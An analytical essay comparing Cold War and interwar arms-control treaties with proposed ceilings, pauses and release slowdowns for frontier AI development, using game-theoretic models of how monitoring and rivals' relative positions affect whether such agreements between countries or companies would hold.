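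### The Jackson amendment and equal ceilings

Many Americans disliked the unequal numbers of launchers. Before Nixon signed SALT I, a State Department official predicted that only the most sophisticated 5% of the public would accept the argument that the Soviet Union had been building missiles and the United States had not. Others would ask why the United States had no such programme.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, turned this complaint into a condition for the next treaty. His amendment asked the president to seek terms that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972, according to Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The amendment did not define equality. In debate, Jackson asked for equal numbers of launchers, while also taking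 account of "throw-weight", the total weight missiles can carry towards their targets.

The demand affected negotiations even when the difference had little military importance. In October 1974, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered ceilings of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, and defended the difference as compensation for British and French missiles. The United States planned to have only 1,976. Kissinger saw no meaningful strategic advantage in 200 more Soviet launchers, but advised President Gerald Ford to insist on equality because of the likely political reaction at home.

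At Vladivostok the following month, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. According to the OSD Historical Office, American planners in 1972 had put the existing totals at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would therefore have to make a small cut, while the United States could build more.

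An equal ceiling does not remove a lead if the follower chooses not to build up to it. If the Soviet Union had filled its allowance and the United States had stuck to its planned 1,976 launchers, the gap would have grown from about 300 to 424. American leaders still preferred an equal limit they might never reach to a lower one that looked inferior. This suggests a government might reject a proportional AI ceiling because of how the numbers look, even if the ceiling would not change its plans.

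Choosing what to count was also difficult. One proposal by James Schlesinger, Ford's defence secretary, would have given each country 1,000 land-based missiles with 3,000 warheads in total, but the Soviet missiles could have carried a total weight, or throw-weight, of 3 million pounds, compared with 1.7 million for the American ones. Kissinger asked colleagues whether equality meant equal launchers and warheads, equal ability to strike first, or equal ability to strike back. The negotiators settled on launchers, which were relatively easy to count, and left throw-weight unlimited.

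Equal ceilings on launchers did not reduce the incentive for a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 land-based missiles with one warhead each. An attacker would have to fire all of them to aim one warhead at each enemy missile. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker needs only 334 and can keep 666 in reserve. Schlesinger therefore distinguished "arms balance", which equal totals could provide, from "arms stability", which also required limits on what the missiles could carry.

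Competition again moved to weapons the ceiling did not clearly cover. The United States was developing long-range cruise missiles, and the Soviet ambassador complained that these could give the Americans 11,000 "free warheads". The Soviet Union was deploying a new bomber, the Backfire, which it refused to count as an intercontinental weapon. Disputes over the two weapons helped delay a treaty for years.

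Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed SALT II with Brezhnev in 1979. It kept the equal ceiling of 2,400 and would have lowered it to 2,250. Jackson still considered the treaty inadequate, despite the equal ceiling. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments nevertheless kept roughly to its limits, which satellites could check, until 1986.

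### What AI has in common with ships and missiles

Governments could count ships and launchers from outside. Warships spent years in shipyards, and the Washington treaty powers had to report when they started and finished each replacement. Satellites could photograph missile silos. A declassified intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault put the number of Soviet land-based launchers at 1,527 on 1 October 1972.

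Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide, and the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find most of the world's AI chips. Training methods are harder to observe, like the number of warheads inside a missile, which satellites cannot see. To deal with hidden warheads, American negotiators proposed counting every missile of a given type as carrying multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) once the Soviet Union had tested that type with them. A similar rule for AI could treat every data centre able to run a banned training job as if it were running one, unless inspectors could show otherwise. Such a rule would also cover many harmless data centres, and it would not limit improvements in algorithms.

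Ships and missiles were also harder to copy than AI models are. The Washington powers promised not to transfer warships to other navies, and even a stolen design would have been useless without a shipyard and several years' work. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, five years before the first successful Soviet test. A trailing AI developer can distil a leader's model within months or steal its weights, so proportional ceilings that cover only research might not preserve an AI lead.

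Speed is another difference. The SALT I talks took two and a half years. According to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 land-based missiles to around 1,500 in that time, moving from slightly behind the United States to well ahead. The talks lasted five times as long as the six-month lag that Gan assumes between the United States and China. If AI negotiations took as long, the positions the two sides wanted to freeze could change completely before anyone signed.

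States owned the ships and missiles, and few states had many. The five Washington powers had nearly all the world's modern capital ships, so they could set a limit for each navy. Private companies own most advanced AI models, and there are many more of them than there were naval powers. Proportional ceilings would shut out start-ups, which have no existing strength on which to base a share, unless governments reserved a share for newcomers. Governments also saved money when they stopped building battleships, whereas an AI company that stops improving its models may lose revenue.

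The size of today's gaps also makes proportional ceilings harder for the trailing side to accept. Japan objected to a 60% ratio and later abandoned the treaty to seek equality. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so a proportional ceiling would give the Chinese laboratories about 6% of the American allowance. China might accept a much higher share, perhaps with access to chips or technology in return, but the United States would then give up part of its lead.

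### A short delay every quarter

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, recommends a much milder limit, in which companies agree on a minimum interval between their frontier releases. The next model would be delayed by about two weeks, and the interval would grow by about two more weeks after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would spend the extra time on safety tests, and could shorten the interval if anyone broke the agreement.

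The post claims that Chinese companies would have little to lose from this, because a delay of one or two weeks each quarter would be small compared with their existing lag, which it assumes is three to six months. It compares them to the Soviet Union, which it describes as slightly behind when SALT began and willing to accept a freeze that preserved a small American advantage.

The claim that waiting hurts a leading company more is partly right. A leading company that waits two weeks may lose its place at the top, while a company six months behind has no such place to lose. But that place rarely lasts long anyway, both companies would lose the same amount of time, and a trailing company also competes with other trailing companies for customers.

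The post also suggests that a follower would close its gap faster if American companies slowed down too, but this holds only if the rule delays the leader more, or if the follower can keep copying while its own releases wait. An equal delay works like a uniform rate limit. If the two developers in the first worked example each lost two of the 13 weeks in every quarter, both would gain about 12.7 points a year instead of 15. The gap would stay at 5 points, and the calendar lag would grow from four months to about 4.7.

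Each step would also restrict companies more. By the post's estimate, frontier models now appear every four to six weeks. If each company released models that often, a 12-week minimum would at least halve releases, and a 24-week minimum would cut them by at least three-quarters. Companies that would agree to the first two weeks might refuse the later steps.

SALT does not support the argument about followers. The Soviet Union was slightly behind in land-based missiles in 1969, as the post says, but it signed only after it had passed the United States. The freeze preserved a Soviet lead in launchers. The Soviet Union refused a US proposal to freeze MIRVs, in which it was behind.

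Japan in 1922 is a better precedent because it accepted a lower ceiling while it was behind. It expected to lose an open race, so it agreed to the ceiling for a limited period in exchange for security near its own coast. Chinese companies that expect to catch up have less reason to accept a deal that preserves the American lead, although a delay of a week or two is a much smaller sacrifice than Japan's.

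These treaties also don't show that rivals prefer to slow down gradually. The Washington powers scrapped unfinished ships and immediately stopped building almost all new battleships, and the missile freeze took effect within weeks of its signing. American officials considered slowing the competition in SALT II by limiting missile tests or annual production, but the two governments based the deal on total numbers. The later START treaties offer the post some support because they gave both sides years to make their cuts, but they set levels for each side to reach and did not limit the speed of research.

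Release dates would be easy to check, as the post points out. But they would not show a company's progress on unreleased models, so a release delay could fail to slow the real competition, much as the limit on launchers left both superpowers free to add warheads.

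## Whether agreements last longer between equal or unequal rivals

A common ceiling lets the trailing developer catch up, while a freeze or a uniform rate limit maintains a gap, so rivals may respect some of these limits for longer than others. In Gan's main example, a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind can hold for about 19 months, compared with about 12 months between equals. But under other plausible assumptions, a pause between unequal rivals can hold no longer than one between equals, or not as long.

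### What a country gains by pausing or racing

Gan imagines that two countries have agreed to pause research on more capable AI while continuing safety research. At a review date, each country either keeps to the pause or secretly resumes. Each values survival at 1 and sole control of the outcome at an additional 4. If both pause or both resume, each expects half of the control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one resumes and 40% if both do. Resuming lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

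| What happens | Calculation for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused.

Monitoring can help only if a country that discovers a breakout would respond. Here it would, because restarting its own research gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. In general, a threat to restart is believable if the control a country would recover is worth more than the extra development cost and risk to everything else it values.

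### How much monitoring a pause needs

Suppose inspectors would discover a cheating country m times a month on average, and its rival has w months to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. The chance of a discovery in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

A cheating country gets 1.0 if inspectors discover it in time and 3.2 if they don't. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter it, because the average of the two payoffs is then 2.5, the same as it gets by keeping to the pause. Monitoring must therefore satisfy

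m ≥ 0.383/w.

The number 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more.

Each country also pays for inspections, at an assumed cost of 27 times m. Since a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country would pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. Deterrence requires this much monitoring when the response window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring a breakout costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

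A 32% chance of discovery is a low standard, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that to one time in ten at the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, inspectors would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even with monitoring, both countries would still race if each expected the other to.

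The cost of 27 is an invented number that covers only resources. If inspectors might also learn military secrets, governments would probably assign monitoring a higher cost. In Gan's example, doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

### Why the time to respond runs out

During the pause, the visible gap between the countries stays the same, but both keep acquiring chips, so a follower that waits longer before cheating needs less time to catch up once it starts.

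| Months into the pause | Leader's time to respond (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the response window falls to 6.89 months. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse to pay for enough monitoring. An inspector who looked only at the two countries' best models would not see why the agreement had stopped being worthwhile.

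How long the agreement can last depends on how fast computing power grows and how quickly the leader can respond. It can last only until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, or if it doubles every six months but the leader needs two months to restart its research. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. After that, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower caught up.

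Gan also considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. If this lowers the risk of a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, the pause becomes more attractive and can last until month 25.5.

Governments could also stop adding chips. If research capacity did not grow, the follower would need as long to catch up late in the pause as at the start, so a shrinking catch-up time would not end the agreement. This inference from the equations supports combining a freeze on capability with a limit on chips, as AI 2040 Plan A does with its cap on chip production.

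### A preserved gap compared with parity

Gan compares pauses between equal rivals with pauses between unequal ones, not ceilings with rate limits. We treat the unequal rivals as countries under a freeze or a uniform rate limit, and the equal rivals as countries that have both reached a common ceiling, but this is an inference.

Between equals, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If any lead were decisive, the other country would have no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring would be enough. Gan therefore assumes that a breakout becomes decisive only after a certain amount of progress, measured by how long that progress would take at full speed from the start of the pause.

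| Rivals | Time to respond at the start (months) | After two years (months) | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month gap, 81% of the follower's progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 5.7 | month 18.9 |
| Six-month gap, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.6 | month 2.5 |
| Six-month gap, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 1.2 | no agreement |
| Equal, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 1.7 | no agreement |
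| Equal, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 3.9 | month 12.4 |
| Equal, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 6.5 | month 22.8 |

Preserving a six-month gap helps most when the follower depends heavily on the leader, because diffusion fades as the follower catches up, while new chips speed up the follower's own research. The earlier doubts about the 81% figure matter here too, because the agreement lasts less than three months if diffusion supplies only 41% of the follower's progress.

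The more compute a rival has, the larger the lead needed for a pause. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, a pause can begin only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much.

A uniform rate limit above zero might give the leader more time than a freeze does, since a cheating follower would have to catch a leader that is still advancing. In the earlier ten-point example, if both developers are allowed to gain 0.5 points a month, a follower that secretly returned to full speed would close most of the gap but never overtake, because its own research adds only 0.25 points a month. It could eventually overtake if its computing power kept growing. Such a limit would also let dangerous capabilities arrive during the agreement, so the countries might value it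 less than a complete pause.

A frontier-only limit gives the leader less time because it lets the follower close much of the gap legally. In the same ten-point example, it cuts the catch-up time from 16.1 months to 6.9 months. If Gan's other numbers applied, an agreement would be barely worthwhile, and even modest growth in computing power would end it.

### The leader can cheat too

The result of 18.9 months assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. This is hard to justify because the leader's stock of chips also grows during the pause. When Gan lets the follower's time to respond shrink, and makes the leader's breakout decisive after 12 months' worth of progress, the agreement ends at month 12.4, as it does between equals. If the breakout needs 18 months' worth of progress, unequal rivals can keep the agreement until month 18.9, and equals until month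 22.8.

Even this comparison may overstate how long agreements between unequal rivals last, because the leader starts six months ahead. Suppose a 12-month lead is decisive for either country. A cheating country has to gain all 12 months if the rivals start equal, but only six if it already leads. The follower then has about six months to respond, less than the 6.89 months that an agreement requires. If an 18-month lead is decisive, an agreement lasts until month 12.4 between unequal rivals and until month 22.8 between equals. By this measure, which is inferred from Gan's formulas, agreements last longer between equals.

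The main example also gives each country half of the control in a race, although a leader would probably expect more than half. If the leader would get 55%, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. If the leader would get 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. If the follower would get 55% instead, it lasts until month 25.7. A country that is behind in capability may therefore need a better position in some other respect to make an agreement last.

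This does not make parity safer in general. Preserving a gap protects the leader but leaves the follower exposed. Which of them is in greater danger depends on how large a lead a country needs before it can use that lead against its rival.

The answer also depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats the follower's breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the leader, but in the simulation described earlier, the follower overtook the leader and the leader still reached top-expert-dominating AI first. If only finishing first matters, cheating doesn't give the follower a decisive advantage in that case. But overtaking might be enough if a country could use a temporary lead to attack or coerce its rival.

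### How dangerous a race has to be

Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration and has no evidence for how much countries value survival and control. The assumed 40% risk from a race is also half the 80% that the same paper calculates from the AI Futures Project's example.

At that higher risk, a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so monitoring could not deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. An agreement can then last only until month 10.4, and the countries would have to get through the first six months of a treaty without a reason to comply.

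If full-speed development carries a risk of only 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth less, so the countries would pay for enough monitoring only for the first few days. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 5.3.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual description of the race and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In Gan's example, a modest change in risk would end the prisoner's dilemma. If a breakout by one country carried a risk of more than 34% instead of 20%, it would be worth less than a mutual pause, and the countries would be in a stag hunt, where the main problem is reassuring each other.

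The two countries in the example also make only one decision, which they cannot change later. Real governments could renew an agreement many times, and the prospect of future cooperation might make them more reluctant to cheat. But false alarms and disputes over inspectors' findings could make cooperation harder.

### When more developers reach the limit

A ceiling that stays in place can bring many developers, not just two, to the same level. Economists have mostly studied what many developers do without a limit, but their models give some indication of how strong the pressure on such a ceiling might be.

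*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several developers compete to build transformative AI first. Each gets a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses how much of its chance of winning to give up for safety. The developer with the highest score wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that would leave every developer with nothing.

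In this model, safety is a relatively small handicap when capabilities can vary widely. Suppose full safety sets a developer back one point. A developer that is 1.5 points ahead can be fully safe and still beat a reckless rival, but one that is half a point ahead can't. This favours a large lead, as long as the leader knows it has one and uses it for safety. The model has no repeated moves, so rivals can't respond to each other's restraint.

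In Gan's model of identical American companies, each one races harder as their number grows.

| Companies | Share of compute for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

With more competitors, each company takes account of a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to win customers from. Two companies would accept a month's delay if it lowered the total hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added together) by 5 percentage points. Four would require a reduction of 10.6 points. Under a rule that bound them all, a reduction of only 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

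These figures assume that adding a company doesn't add danger unless the companies also speed up. If each new company adds danger of its own, companies may put less into research as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five companies.

These companies start level but still race, because even a small head start improves a company's odds. Immediate publication by every company removes this contest. It also makes each company take account of all the danger its research adds, since any discovery advances every company's models. If the contest disappeared but research stayed separate, three companies would spend 0.33% of their compute on capability, compared with 0.06% under immediate publication.

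A common ceiling makes companies equal but doesn't provide this protection, because a company that secretly exceeds the ceiling can still get ahead. This suggests that the pressure to cheat or to raise the ceiling will grow as more companies reach it. Publishing research might relieve that pressure, but only if companies publish quickly and keep almost nothing back. A company that publishes late keeps its head start until then, and one that keeps some research private still has a reason to race.

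*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies moves resources from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous if someone builds it. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new company brings its own compute.

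Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and ways for companies to commit themselves can help in some circumstances. But mergers would also concentrate power, which the AI Futures Project wants to prevent by bringing rivals level. The effect of having more companies is a reason to worry about a ceiling that many developers can reach, because they might resume a harmful race when the ceiling ended.

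### Companies that slow down once they are level

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe how two companies might slow down together without a government forcing them. Each company can change its speed at any time and see what the other has done. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a steady pace. A disaster may end both companies' profits, but only while the best model is above the threshold. A company earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's improves.

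Whether the companies race or slow down depends on the disaster rate above the threshold. Suppose this rate is constant, the threshold rises at half the companies' maximum speed, and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. If the rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, the companies race and won't stay at the threshold together. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a company would do better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

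In the equilibrium where the companies slow down, a leader already at the threshold advances only as fast as the threshold rises, while the trailing company develops at full speed until it catches up. Both then advance at the same rate as the threshold. The threshold therefore works much like a rising capability ceiling, and the leader accepts the loss of its lead.

The leader waits for the follower to catch up only because it expects the follower to then stop racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the threshold of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. If the follower would keep racing after catching up, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races.

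The companies can slow down as equals because each can see the other speed up and respond at once. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where companies can hide new models for a fixed time before release, a company can build a lead before its rival notices. With the same profits and speeds as before, and a discount rate of 3, their formula implies that the companies can keep to the threshold if they hide progress for no more than about 0.2 units of time when the disaster rate is 0.7, or about 0.6 units when it is 0.9. When the disaster rate is 1 or more, they can keep to the threshold however long progress stays hidden.

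Monitoring matters just as much between equal countries in Gan's model. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. At half the cost, the formula implies that an agreement could last about 11 months. Equal rivals may therefore be able to keep an agreement, but only if they can see each other's progress quickly and cheaply. Fudenberg and Koh's model covers only two companies, so it doesn't show whether a dozen companies at a ceiling could keep one.

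### Whether a trailing country would give up its chance of parity

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei argued that a close AI race between the United States and China would leave little room for caution. If the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", he said, it would be rational for both to keep going because AI has so much economic and military value. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead making its systems safe. He recommended export controls on chips to create such a lead.

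This is a good argument about slowing down alone, since a country can give up only a lead it has. It is weaker for agreements, because equal rivals can slow down together without either giving up a lead. Amodei doubted that China and the United States would do this without truly compelling evidence of danger, which he did not think anyone had yet. He was more hopeful about Western companies, because one law can bind them all. Fudenberg and Koh's results partly support him. They find that equal rivals race when the danger is low but can slow down when it is high enough.

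The opposite view is that a follower won't sign an agreement that gives up its chance of parity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower never slows down until it has caught up. The Soviet Union would not freeze multiple-warhead missiles while it was behind, and Japan accepted its lower naval ceiling only for a time.

Gan's game leaves out much of this problem, because a pause gives each country the same share of control that it would expect from a race. The payoffs leave some room, but not much, for those shares to differ. With a 12-month response window, a follower that expected half of the control from a race would accept a pause that gave it at least about 43%. A leader would refuse a pause with equal shares if it expected more than about two-thirds of the control from a race.

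That room shrinks as the pause continues and monitoring becomes more expensive. By month 18, when the response window is 7.1 months, the follower would demand almost half the control to stay in the agreement. A follower could therefore accept a freeze on slightly unfavourable terms and later insist on parity, even if neither country's models had changed.
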